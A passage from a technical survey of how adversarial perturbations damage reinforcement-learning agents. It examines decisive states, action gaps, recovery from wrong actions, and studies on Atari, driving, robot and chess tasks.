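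Suppose that 100 steps remain, that the agent earns one point for every step that ends in the good state, and that it plays perfectly until someone disturbs it. In Cliff, any player loses 100 points after one wrong action, and all of that loss is the task part. In Loop, a perfect player loses only one point after a wrong action, but an agent that never finds its way back loses all 100, so the task part is 1 and the recovery shortfall is 99. An experimenter who sees only the scores would find the same 100-point loss after one wrong action in both cases.

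The recovery shortfall can also be negative. Say the best possible driver would expect 10 points from a junction, but the agent expects only 8 because it often crashes on the road it normally takes. An attacker makes it turn onto an easier road that is worth 7 points to any driver, so the agent loses one point. The task part of this loss is 3, and the recovery shortfall is −2 because the wrong turn took the agent away from the road it drives badly.

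How much of the loss is attributed to the perturbed steps also depends partly on which value functions are used. If V* and Q* replace V and Q in Kakade and Langford's formula, the sum measures the loss relative to perfect play, which includes the agent's own mistakes. For the Loop agent that never returns, the perturbed step then accounts for only one point, and each of the next 99 steps accounts for one more because a perfect player would have gone back.

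Both sums come to 100. If we measure the loss using the agent's own values, everything the policy does after the attack counts as normal, however badly it plays. A handful of wrong actions can therefore account for the whole loss even if the agent then makes dozens more mistakes by itself.

Perfect play may be an unfair standard for a machine that can't achieve it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't do everything their expert can. One example is a robot arm that can move a peg close to a hole but, without a sense of touch, may be unable to insert it as well as a person would. Measured against a person, the arm's recovery shortfall would include losses that training could not remove. The paper leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of a problem's difficulty when the learner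 can't match the expert.

### Gates, tightropes and piecework

Three toy tasks show what we can and can't learn from the size of the smallest attack that ruins the agent's return. Each task lasts 100 steps and has a maximum return of 1, with no discounting. The agent normally takes the right action at every step, and the attacker can force a wrong action at any step.

- **Gate:** one particular step is fatal if wrong, and the other 99 don't matter.
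- **Tightrope:** every step is fatal if wrong, and the agent receives its reward only if it reaches the end.
- **Piecework:** each correct step pays 0.01, and a wrong step forfeits only its own payment.

| Task | Fewest wrong actions that cut the return to 0 | Expected loss from one wrong action at a random step | Expected return if each step goes wrong with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
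| Tightrope | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Piecework | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the gate task, a randomly timed mistake has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on the step that matters, where it loses everything. In piecework, a mistake always loses 0.01, so the average loss is the same in both tasks. In the last column, the gate agent has to get only one step right, which it does with probability 0.99. The tightrope agent has to get all 100 right, which it does with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A second mistake on the tightrope adds nothing to the loss because V is already zero after the first.

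An attack that ruins an episode with one wrong action shows that the loss need not be a sum of small losses from many mistakes. It doesn't show whether only a few states are decisive or a mistake at almost any step would ruin the episode. Randomly timed mistakes can distinguish these two cases, because they usually do little harm when only a few states are decisive. But they would also do little harm if each mistake lost only a small amount of reward, so an experimenter needs both tests. This is why the random-timing control in Yu and colleagues' experiments is so useful.

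Gates and tightropes are the two ends of a scale. If a wrong action is fatal at g of the 100 steps, a single well-timed one loses the whole return as long as g is at least 1. A wrong action at a random step lowers the return by g/100 on average, and a 1% error rate leaves an expected return of 0.99^g. With ten fatal steps, that average loss is 0.1 and the expected return is about 0.90. Many real tasks probably lie in between. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) resampled the actions of language-model search agents and found that over half the states had almost no effect on the outcome and about 10% had a strong one.

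In all three toy tasks the loss comes entirely from the task, since even a perfect player couldn't undo it. A policy that recovers badly can produce similar losses in a forgiving task. If each good step in Loop gives a reward of 0.01, the task is piecework for a player that always goes straight back. An agent that never goes back is close to walking a tightrope in the same task. One wrong action at the first step removes its whole return, a randomly timed one removes about 0.5 on average, and a 1% error rate leaves about 0.63.

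The figures in the table also assume that the attacker can force any action. An attacker who can only perturb observations might be able to change the policy's action at just one step of the tightrope task. A randomly timed perturbation would then cause an average loss of 0.01, the same as in the gate task, while a randomly timed wrong action would still cause a loss of 1. Perturbing observations at random steps therefore tests the task and the policy together, so good results don't show that the task tolerates wrong actions.

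### The action gap

Older work suggests that an agent's choice should be hard to flip in states where the wrong action would lose a lot of return. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) set out to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. In a task with two actions, the action gap of a state is the difference between the two actions' Q* values, which equals the task part of the action loss for the worse action. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, the agent still ranks the actions correctly. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly, but the mistake loses very little return.

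Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a positive gap no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ, for constants c and ζ. A larger ζ means small positive gaps are rarer. The return lost through estimation errors is then at most proportional to the largest error raised to the power 1 + ζ, so the loss shrinks faster than the error. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95, the estimation error shrank roughly as γ^k over k rounds of computation, and the lost return shrank roughly as γ^(1.85k).

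In the gate and tightrope tasks, the gap at a fatal step is 1, so estimates can be wrong by almost 0.5 before the agent makes a fatal mistake. In piecework, the gap is 0.01, so an error just over 0.005 can cause a mistake. The mistakes that lose the most reward therefore require the largest estimation errors. But ζ doesn't distinguish the gate task from the tightrope task either, because neither has any small positive gaps and the formula excludes the gate task's 99 harmless steps, where the gap is zero.

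The protection lasts only while the estimates stay within half a gap of the truth, and an attacker chooses perturbations that push them further. In the Pong example from Lin and colleagues, a small perturbation flipped an action that the agent strongly preferred. They compare their rule for timing attacks to Farahmand's gap, but they compute the rule from the network's own outputs instead of from Q*. It therefore finds states where the agent strongly prefers one action, which may differ from the states where the choice has a large effect on the return.

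For robots with continuous actions, a gap taken over all possible actions can identify the wrong moments as decisive. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define a state's criticality as the largest drop in expected outcome that a small, bounded error in the action can cause. They tested this measure on robots trained by imitation, including a simulated arm that has to grasp a hammer and drive in a nail. In the hammer demonstration they plot, criticality was highest just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A measure based on the best action's Q minus the average Q over all actions missed this phase and peaked when the robot was in contact with objects.

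Ciftci and colleagues argue that a state can be sensitive to arbitrary actions without being sensitive to small errors. That is plausible, and it matters for observation attacks too, since a small change to the observation may shift a robot's action only slightly. But they estimate their measure with an adversary that keeps disturbing the robot at later steps, so a high score may partly reflect later mistakes, and the measure isn't quite an action loss.

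## If a few steps suffice, are the other steps safe?

The gate and tightrope tasks illustrate that a low count of perturbed steps doesn't show whether the other steps are safe. Three kinds of test can help answer that question, and researchers have mostly run them on different tasks and agents.

### Three tests of concentration

The random-timing test compares perturbing well-chosen steps with perturbing the same number of random ones, as Yu and colleagues did in four Atari games. Kos and Song made a similar comparison with evenly spaced perturbations. The test is the easiest of the three to run, but it compares only two averages. When random perturbations do little harm, most steps must have withstood that particular attack. The test doesn't show which steps did, or whether they would withstand a better attack.

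The remaining-steps test attacks every step except those a timed attack would pick. If the damage is concentrated in the excluded steps, this attack should fail even though it perturbs far more steps. The closest published experiments come from research on explaining trained policies, and they replace the agent's actions instead of perturbing its observations.

The damage-per-step test measures the loss at each step separately and shows how the losses are distributed. In the gate task, all the loss would come from one step, while on the tightrope every step would show the same total loss. Sun and colleagues ran this test on a recorded drive in the TORCS racing simulator. Grushin, Woods and colleagues ran it on a sample of steps in two Atari games in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The test needs a simulator that can replay the same moment many times. If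 it changes only one action per run, it also misses any harm that requires two wrong actions.

### A map of danger along one drive

Sun and colleagues recorded a single drive by their DDPG agent and mapped the predicted danger of each of 200 steering commands at each step. They treated a predicted shift of up to 0.5 across the road as safe. They then replayed the drive in the simulator from the same starting conditions, forced a given command at a given step, and recorded whether the car crashed. The predictions identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

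The replays are better evidence than the predictions because they show what happened after each command. They separate steps where some command causes a crash from steps where none does, which is close to the definition of a decisive state. In the worked example of an attack at step 64, the predictions had shown no serious danger from any command at step 36.

The map covers only one drive, and Sun and colleagues don't report the share of steps at which a crash was possible. The replays forced the commands directly, so the map shows which states are decisive but not which are flippable.

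For the second driver that Sun and colleagues tested, the A3C agent, their danger measure favoured attacking between steps 105 and 135, when the car was close to a corner. They explain that the car is unstable there, so a wrong command easily causes a collision. Lin and colleagues' preference rule favoured steps 65 to 95, when the same car was on a straight.

### Why a confident agent may have little to lose

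Lin and colleagues reason that if a well-trained agent gives every action the same probability, all the actions must be equally good, and that if it strongly prefers one, taking another would reduce the reward. But their argument doesn't establish how much reward would be lost. The TORCS agent earns reward for speed along the road and loses some for straying from the centre. Sun and colleagues explain that its preference is so strong on the straight because it can gain more reward there.

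The way A3C learns may add to the problem. If one action is always slightly better than the others, training tends to keep raising its probability, so the agent can end up almost certain about a choice that makes very little difference.

The rule can also miss dangerous states. Suppose four of five steering positions are equally good and the fifth sends the car over a cliff. A well-trained agent may give each good position a probability of 0.25 and the fatal one a probability of 0, so the preference score is only 0.25. On an empty road where one position is slightly better than the rest, the agent may choose it 99% of the time, for a score of about 0.99. An attacker who follows the rule would therefore attack on the empty road rather than near the cliff.

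A DQN agent's Q estimates are in units of reward, so the gaps between them should reflect how much reward depends on the choice of action. But Lin and colleagues' rule converts the estimates to probabilities, which hides the difference between large gaps and very large ones. With two actions and a conversion temperature of 1, a gap of 5 points gives a score of 0.987 and a gap of 50 points gives 1.000.

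In some games the rule works reasonably well. Sun and colleagues found that the preference score and their own danger measure followed similar trends along the same trajectories in Pong and Breakout. This is probably because the agent's main task in both games is to move the paddle to the ball. The agent has little reason to prefer one direction until a point or a life depends on it.

Grushin and colleagues checked a version of the preference score against measured losses in Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. They tested an A3C agent and an agent trained with APE-X, a relative of DQN. For each agent and game, they sampled 1,000 steps, each from a different episode. They replaced the agent's actions with random ones for 1 to 32 steps in a row, and repeated this until they had a reliable estimate of the average loss.

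The relationship between score and loss was noisy and weak. In Beamrider, the A3C agent lost almost nothing when it took up to four random actions from many of its highest-scoring steps. In Pong, the A3C agent's steps with middling scores seemed more dangerous than those scores indicated. The loss also depended on the number of random actions. In Beamrider, a single random action did little harm unless the score was above 5, but sixteen in a row usually hurt the agent even at a score as low as 1.

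Grushin and colleagues also criticise the usual way of judging a timing rule, which is to interfere at the steps it selects and see how far the reward falls. This test penalises false alarms but tends to miss dangerous steps that the rule scores low. If a game had 50 decisive steps and a rule found five, the rule could do very well on the test, and the other 45 would look safe only because nobody had interfered at them.

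Each agent also played 100 Beamrider episodes with no attacker. The score just before death was among the top 5% of all scores in 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, so the score does contain useful information. But a person who supervised only the steps with the top 5% of scores would have missed most of the deaths.

### How much of an episode needs the policy?

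Another way to look for unimportant steps is to replace some of the policy's decisions and see whether the agent still succeeds. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) did this in *Ranking Policy Decisions* by making the agent repeat its previous action.

They first ran each agent many times, using this default action in a different random selection of states each time. A run passed if it earned enough reward and failed otherwise. They then scored each state by comparing the outcomes of runs where the agent followed its policy there with those where it took the default action. The scoring formulas come from software testing, where engineers use them to find the part of a program most likely to contain a bug.

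Pouget and colleagues then let the agent follow its policy only in the top-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. They added states in order of rank until the agent recovered 90% of its original reward. In Atari, they measured reward relative to a player that acts at random. The table shows the share of steps at which the agent was following its policy when it reached 90%, for a selection of tasks. CartPole is a simulated cart that balances a pole. The table also shows the results for adding states in random order, and for using a random action as the default.

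| Task | Ranked states, repeat previous action | Random order, repeat previous action | Ranked states, random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 69% | 61% |
| Krull | 35% | 98% | Not reported |
| Pong | 42% | 78% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 99% | 95% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 91% | Not reported |
| Phoenix | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| Riverraid | 99% | 100% | Never recovered |
| StarGunner | 99% | 100% | 98% |

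In CartPole, the agent could repeat its previous action at nearly four-fifths of the steps and still do well. When it used the same approach in 23 Atari games, it recovered its performance in only 4 of them while following its policy at fewer than 60% of steps. In 13 others, it needed the policy for at least 84% of steps. In the remaining 6, including Boxing and Alien, it never recovered its performance.

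These results are weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Pouget and colleagues write there that the simplified policies often use the default action in 90% of states, but at the 90% reward level this is true only in Breakout. Even in Breakout, the agent followed its policy rather than the default action at 54% of steps, because it visited the other 10% of states so often.

The Atari percentages are probably too high, though, because of how Pouget and colleagues grouped states. The same screen rarely appears twice, so they shrank each one to 18 by 14 pixels with a few levels of grey and treated screens that then matched as one state. The agent must either follow its policy throughout a group or use the default throughout, so if a group contains one decisive moment, the agent has to follow its policy in the harmless ones too. When they grouped Breakout screens by ball and paddle position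 instead, the share of steps fell from 54% to 41%.

The agent also used the default action in any group that had not come up during the ranking runs. In Boxing, 75% of the states it visited were in such groups, and it recovered only 30% of its reward. This result is therefore weak evidence about how many steps in Boxing matter. Where an agent did recover its reward, the percentage of steps shows only that this many were enough. Fewer might be enough with a better ranking or grouping.

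Two later studies ranked states differently. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) scored each decision by its causal effect, the expected reward after the policy's action minus the expected reward after a random one. This is essentially the action loss averaged over random actions, so it fits the question here better than the original scores. In twenty small grid worlds with lava to avoid, it did about as well overall as the original ranking.

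Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, argue that a single state can't be especially important, particularly in complex environments. They found and ranked clusters of states whose decisions matter together. In the games Bowling and Krull, this worked better than the original ranking, but results elsewhere were mixed. They infer that Krull has a set of states that individually have little effect but together recover much of the reward.

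Levin and Chockler's general claim is hard to reconcile with the TORCS result, where one wrong command usually led to a crash or loss of control. But they measured what an agent needs to succeed, which can be very different from what can make it fail.

### Why success needs more steps than failure

Suppose the ball in Pong will arrive in 12 steps and the paddle must move ten places to meet it, one place per step. The agent can waste two steps but not three, so an attacker who can make the paddle stand still needs to do so at only three of the 12 steps, or 25%. If an experimenter uses standing still as the default action, the agent needs its policy for at least ten steps, or 83%. Yet a test that changes one step at a time would find no damage, because the agent can make up for one lost step.

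Published results show the same gap. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, perturbing 3.9% of steps made a Pong agent lose every point, whereas Pouget and colleagues' agent needed its policy for 42% of steps to keep most of its reward. In Seaquest, perturbing 13.5% of steps removed 72% of the score of Yu and colleagues' agent, while Pouget and colleagues' agent needed its policy for 92% of steps. These comparisons are rough because the agents differed and Pouget and colleagues stopped each Atari episode after 600 steps. Still, an agent may need its policy for most of its steps even though an attacker needs to disrupt only a few.

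### Harmless under which action?

An agent may be able to do without its policy at a step only because the default action there happens to be good, and a different action could still do harm. If the default in the paddle example is to repeat the previous action, the agent needs its policy only twice, to start the paddle and to stop it. The other ten steps look unimportant, but the agent loses the point if an attacker makes the paddle stand still at three of the steps when it should be moving.

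Changing the default had a large effect in some of Pouget and colleagues' tasks. With random actions instead of repeated ones, the share of steps that needed the policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. They write that the choice of default has no effect on their conclusions. That may be fair for their main claim, that their ranking helps to simplify policies, but the default clearly affects which steps look safe.

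Random actions are a harder test than repeated ones in most of these tasks, but an attacker could do more damage by choosing the worst action. If one of Pong's six actions would lose the point and the other five are harmless, a random action loses a sixth of a point on average, while the worst action loses a whole point. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier summary of Grushin and colleagues' work, specifies random replacement actions instead of adversarial ones.

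Grushin and colleagues replaced an agent's actions with random ones to estimate how many mistakes in a row it can make before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. With a limit of one unit of reward in Beamrider, the average was about nine mistakes for the A3C agent and five for the APE-X agent. An attacker who chose the worst action each time could probably reach the limit sooner.

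*RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, a tool that comes close to the remaining-steps test. It trains a second network to choose steps where a random action can replace the agent's own, while keeping the final reward as close as possible to normal. Because it replaces the actions at all the chosen steps in the same run, it can detect harm that builds up over several mistakes. But it too uses random actions, so an attacker who picks the actions deliberately might still do harm at the chosen steps.

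### When an attack finds nothing

Testing with a real attack instead of random actions still doesn't show that the other steps are safe, because the attack may not cause the most harmful mistake. Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate this with a second grid, whose exits are again worth +1 and −1. At one square, the agent normally goes right, towards the better exit. The attack pushes it away from that move without choosing a replacement, and the agent goes down, but reaching the worse exit requires a different move. However the attacker times its perturbations, the agent never scores below 0, although an attacker who could choose the move would bring the score down to −1.

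Qiaoben and colleagues include Lin and colleagues' timed attack in this criticism, which isn't quite fair, because that attack does aim for a particular action, the one the agent ranks lowest. But that action may not be the most harmful, especially if the attacker plans to interfere again later, because the agent ranks actions as if no one will interfere.

Qiaoben and colleagues did not test a timed attack, so their argument about timing is theoretical. Their results from attacking at every step show how much the search method can matter. Under their imitation attack, a DQN agent that usually scored about 2,250 points in Beamrider scored 308 when they computed each perturbation in a single gradient step, and 6.6 when they used ten smaller steps with the same limit on the perturbation.

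The more thorough search sometimes did less damage. In Qbert, the single-step version left an A2C agent with 47 points, while the ten-step version left it with 301. A tester therefore can't assume that a step is safe just because it withstood the more thorough search.

### Assuming the worst

One way around this problem is to assume that the agent takes the worst possible action wherever nobody has checked its policy. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) does this in a grid world with lava and slippery tiles. The grid has 196 states, one for each combination of the agent's position and direction. A state passes if an agent starting there is certain to stay out of the lava.

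Their method starts with a complete model of the environment and no information about the policy. For each state, it calculates the chance of staying safe if the agent always takes the worst action, and again if it always takes the best. A state passes if even the worst actions are safe enough, and fails if even the best aren't. The method then looks up what the policy does in the states where the choice of action makes the most difference, and repeats the calculation with those actions fixed.

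Pranger and colleagues classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, after looking up the policy in 33 of them. When they chose states in random order, they had to look up almost all of them to do the same. The classification amounts to a remaining-steps test that assumes the worst possible actions in the 163 unchecked states, and the grid world passes it. An agent that starts in a safe state cannot reach the lava whatever it does in the unchecked states, so an attack confined to those states could not put it there, however large the perturbations.

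The number of states to check also depends on the policy. Pranger and colleagues trained that agent from a single starting position. For a second agent, trained from random starting positions, one round of at most ten look-ups was enough. When the method finds an unsafe decision, it gives more weight to the states that lead there, so a policy with more mistakes takes longer to check.

The result covers only safety. An agent that turns on the spot forever never touches the lava, but it doesn't reach the goal either. Reaching the goal presumably depends on the agent's decisions in more states.

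Pranger and colleagues also had a complete model of a drone-navigation task, which they used to check policies across 25,517 states. For the two highest levels of simulated wind noise, they found 15 and 775 states in which the drone behaved unsafely although it could have stayed safe. For the Atari game Skiing, whose model has about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. The agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. But testing only a sample loses the guarantee, because a group can pass even if it contains an untested state in which the agent would crash.

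## How much of the concentration comes from the task?

Even a skilled Breakout player loses a life after missing the ball. If most decisive states come from rules like this, every agent that plays the game will meet them, and training can only make them harder to exploit. Better training could remove them if they instead come from how badly a particular agent recovers.

### Mistakes that no player can undo

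In Pong, the task alone can make a few moments decisive. Suppose the ball will arrive in d steps, and the paddle is m places from where it needs to be and moves one place per step. A move in the wrong direction leaves the paddle m + 1 places away with d − 1 steps left. If m + 1 ≤ d − 1, or equivalently d − m ≥ 2, the paddle can still arrive in time and the mistake loses nothing. Otherwise, the player loses the point even if every later move is perfect. The task part of the action loss, V* − Q*, can therefore be zero for most of the ball's flight and then jump to a whole point, with no smaller losses in between because Pong gives no reward between points.

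In Breakout, an agent that misses the ball loses a life and any points it would still have scored in that life. In a driving task, a car that has started to slide in a corner may leave the road whatever the agent does next.

Mistakes matter less for the simulated robot HalfCheetah. It earns reward at every step for running forward, and in the standard version the episode continues even if it falls over, whereas a fall ends a Hopper or Walker2d episode. A stumble should therefore slow a perfect HalfCheetah agent only a little. The counts from Sun and colleagues fit this, since attacks had to perturb more steps in HalfCheetah than in Hopper or Walker2d. But the robots also differ in their bodies and in how well their agents had learned, so the counts are only weak evidence.

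### Do different policies share their decisive states?

If the task determines which states are decisive, people should be able to spot them without studying any particular agent. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) showed 72 people six Pong positions and asked in which ones it was critical to take a particular action. The participants agreed that two were critical, both with the ball close to the paddle. In the other four, the paddle had plenty of time. The researchers picked clear cases, so we can't conclude that people would agree on harder ones.

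Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, looked for such states automatically. They score a state by

SI(s) = Var_a[Q(s,a)],

where the action a is drawn uniformly at random. This is the variance of the return before anyone knows the action, minus the average variance that remains once they do. It measures how much the choice of action affects the outcome.

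In a maze of 121 cells, where a column of cliffs had a single gap, the score was highest in the gap. In Breakout, it was high when the agent had to move the paddle to avoid losing the ball, and low in a later frame, when the paddle was already certain to hit the ball. In Walker2d, it was high when the robot had to push off with one leg while swinging the other forward.

A person would probably pick these moments from the rules or the physics alone. But the Breakout and Walker2d examples are a few frames from single runs, and Karino and colleagues chose in advance to call the top 10% of states critical. Their results therefore don't show what share of states is decisive. The score also uses the agent's own Q-values, so it includes the recovery shortfall.

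Agents did learn better when they experimented less in high-scoring states and more elsewhere. In the maze, this cut the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route from 22,815 to 6,450. In Walker2d, it eventually gave higher returns than a control that limited experimentation by about as much but regardless of the state.

In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether policies share decisive states. They trained one network to predict from video whether a Pong agent would win a 200-step episode. A second network, the detector, learned to pick out a small set of frames from which the first could still predict the result. They then perturbed the agent's actions, rather than its observations, in the 30 states that the detector ranked highest, which made up 15% of the episode.

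The table shows how far the win rate fell. The detector in the last column was trained on several policies, and the last three rows show attacks on policies that neither detector was trained on.

| Policy attacked | 30 random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| New random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
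| Different amount of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
| Different network architecture | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

(The paper prints the 54.9 as a rise, presumably because of a missing minus sign. The falls may also be relative rather than in percentage points, since the agents won only 61% and 81% of the episodes in the two sets of recordings.)

The last column is the best evidence here that different policies share decisive states. In the states the detector picked, wrong actions hurt policies it had not been trained on almost as much as those it had. This fits with Pouget and colleagues' finding that good and bad CartPole policies mostly agree in the top-ranked states. But Liu and colleagues varied only the random seed, the length of training and the network architecture. Agents trained with the same method may recover badly in the same states, so some of the overlap could come from shared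 weaknesses rather than from the game.

The detector trained on one policy did worse than random choice on new policies. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own distribution of states, so a detector needs varied examples to generalise. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the detector failed to recognise the decisive states, not that the new policies had different ones. The detector may also have failed because a frame can predict the result without being decisive. Once the ball has passed the paddle, for example, the point is lost whatever the policy does.

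Perturbing the best 30 states did 1.3 to 1.7 times as much harm as perturbing 30 random ones (the random column), which suggests that the damage was only moderately concentrated. In Yu and colleagues' Pong experiment, by contrast, randomly timed perturbations did little harm. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues perturbed 3.9% of steps, while Liu and colleagues perturbed 15%. Another is that many of Yu and colleagues' perturbations may have failed to change the agent's action, whereas Liu and colleagues perturbed the actions directly.

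### When the attacker can change every action

If an attacker can change actions directly, they can flip the agent's decision in any state, and the network's perception no longer affects which steps are vulnerable. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) tested such attacks in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, and several walking tasks. They limited the total size of the changes over a window of 5 or 10 steps. One attack had the same limit at every step, while the other used a copy of the simulator to look ahead and could divide the total unevenly across the steps.

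When attacks were limited to the smallest total change and a 5-step window, only the look-ahead attack hurt the PPO agent in Lunar Lander. But Lee and colleagues found that a version of this attack that concentrated its changes in a few strong bursts did less damage than one that spread them out. The bursts tended to switch off the vertical thrusters, but the agent could sometimes fire them again in time to avoid a free fall. When the changes were spread out, the agent drifted further from its normal path and couldn't recover.

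This is evidence that damage doesn't always come from a few decisive moments. In Lunar Lander, several small mistakes in a row can cause damage that one large mistake can't. This doesn't contradict the few-step results, though, because the limit was on the total size of the changes, not the number of steps, so the attacker could spread the changes out without penalty. There is also a limit to how wrong a single action can be, since a thruster that is already off can't be turned down further.

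The form of the failure also depended on the agent, even on the same task. Under attack, the PPO agent kept firing its engines and failed to land, so it lost reward gradually over many steps as it burned fuel. The DQN-type agent crashed immediately and lost reward all at once.

In the robot tasks, the attack with an equal limit at every step made returns more variable in Hopper and Walker, leaving some episodes unharmed. In HalfCheetah, it lowered the whole range of returns. This would make sense if returns in Hopper and Walker depend on whether the robot falls, while HalfCheetah loses reward gradually. But the comparison is rough because the robots have different numbers of joints and the limits weren't adjusted for this.

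### Which wrong actions count?

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a state as proportional to the variance of Q* across actions. Since Q* assumes perfect play afterwards, this measure depends only on the task. In their experiments, they set criticality by hand. In a simple tennis game, for example, it was 1 when the ball was coming towards the agent and 0 when the ball was moving away. An agent that used these values to decide how far ahead to look when updating its Q estimates matched the computer opponent in about half the usual training time.

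They then object to their own idea with the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The car seems to be in a harmless state, but it may hit a wall if the driver suddenly turns the wheel. By the definition used so far, that state would be decisive too. If nearly every state has some disastrous action, the task doesn't concentrate the danger at all.

How much of the concentration comes from the task depends on how large the wrong action can be and how long it lasts. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues call an open highway uncritical, but they consider only slight turns and slight changes of speed. In the drive that Sun and colleagues mapped, at least one step had no steering command that looked dangerous, but each command lasted only one step. Holding the same command for a second or two might give a very different result.

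Researchers also summarise the available actions in different ways, and their measures can disagree completely. Suppose a car has five steering positions, and an episode scores 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it crashes.

| Measure | One position crashes | Four positions crash |
|---|---|---|
| Largest action loss | 1 | 1 |
| Best Q minus average Q, one of the measures in Huang, Bhatia and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.8 |
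| Variance of Q, as in Karino and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Best Q minus second-best Q | 0 | 1 |

If an attacker can cause any action, both states are equally dangerous, and only the first and third measures give them equal scores. If the agent sometimes acts at random, the second state is four times as dangerous, which matches the best-minus-average measure. The last measure does not detect the danger in the first state. If only one action is fatal, the variance shrinks as the number of harmless actions grows, even though the fatal action is just as bad.

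Spielberg and Azaria suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on how the agent currently behaves. That would handle the empty road example, but the measure would then depend partly on the policy. For robustness to attack, the relevant actions are those an attacker can cause, and if the attacker can make only small changes to observations, these depend on the network. The task determines how much harm each wrong action would do, but not which ones an attacker can cause.

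### Comparing with perfect play

Measuring the task's contribution exactly requires the optimal value functions V* and Q*, which are unknown for Atari games and driving but known for small board games, which are fully solved. In tic-tac-toe, where perfect play leads to a draw, the rules alone make the second move more dangerous than the first. The first move is never decisive because all nine squares keep the draw, but the second always is because some replies lose against a perfect opponent. Seven of the eight replies lose after a corner opening, and four lose after a centre or edge opening.

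Chess is solved only for positions with few pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a database that gives the result under perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. They call a move a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, which means that its V* − Q* is positive. They looked for blunders in 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments.

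Positions where only one move was a blunder were especially common, as were positions where all but one were. The share of legal moves that were blunders predicted human mistakes much better than the player's strength did. In a test where half the moves were blunders, a predictor using only this share was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock.

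Anderson and colleagues also fitted a simple formula in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for amateurs and 100 for top players. Under this formula, an amateur blunders about 0.7% of the time when a tenth of the moves are blunders and 37.5% of the time when nine-tenths are. A top player blunders about 8% of the time in the second case. The position therefore greatly affects how often a player blunders, though skill clearly matters too.

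The study by Anderson and colleagues comes closest to measuring V* − Q* over many real decisions, but it doesn't show how concentrated the danger is. They left out positions where no move was a blunder, which are needed to calculate the share of positions that are decisive. They also studied human mistakes in endgames, not attacks on trained agents.

Researchers have used strong engines to estimate the gap between the best and second-best moves throughout whole games of chess. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) found long quiet stretches where the gap was small, and volatile ones where it was often large. In about 100 human games and 100 engine games, the frequency of a gap of size Δ fell roughly as Δ^−1.84. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) found an exponent of 1.35 for the winners of championship games.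 Part of the difference may be because Barthelemy left out exchanges of pieces, which usually have one obvious reply and a large gap.

Both curves imply strong concentration. If they held from a hundredth of a pawn up to ten pawns, Barthelemy's curve would put 46% of the total gap in the 2% of positions where the gap is more than one pawn, and Chacoma and Billoni's would put 78% in 12% of positions. The engine's scores are only estimates, though. Chacoma and Billoni point out that with perfect evaluation the gap could take only three values, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss.

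A position can have a small gap between its best and second-best moves and still allow a disastrous one. Chacoma and Billoni call a position "not very decisive" when its three best moves are within 0.02 pawns of each other. They exclude irrational moves, such as giving away a bishop for nothing, but an attacker who could choose the move would have no reason to avoid these, and most chess positions have at least one.

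Even if the rules fix the gap in every position, the players affect which positions occur. When Chacoma and Billoni simulated games with random legal moves, the average gap was up to four times as large as in championship games, and the average for beginners' games was in between. They conclude that good players aim for positions with small gaps, where the opponent is more likely to make a mistake. A simpler explanation is that good players rarely leave a piece where the opponent can take it without losing anything in return.

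The same thing can happen in Pong. In the earlier example, the ball arrives in 12 steps and the paddle has to move ten places. An agent that moves at once gets there with two steps to spare, and a wrong-way move is fatal only at the last step. An agent that waits for two steps and then moves also returns the ball every time, but a wrong-way move is fatal at 11 of the 12 steps. Even a perfect player couldn't recover from these mistakes, so every loss belongs to the task part, but the second agent spends far more time in states where one wrong move is fatal.

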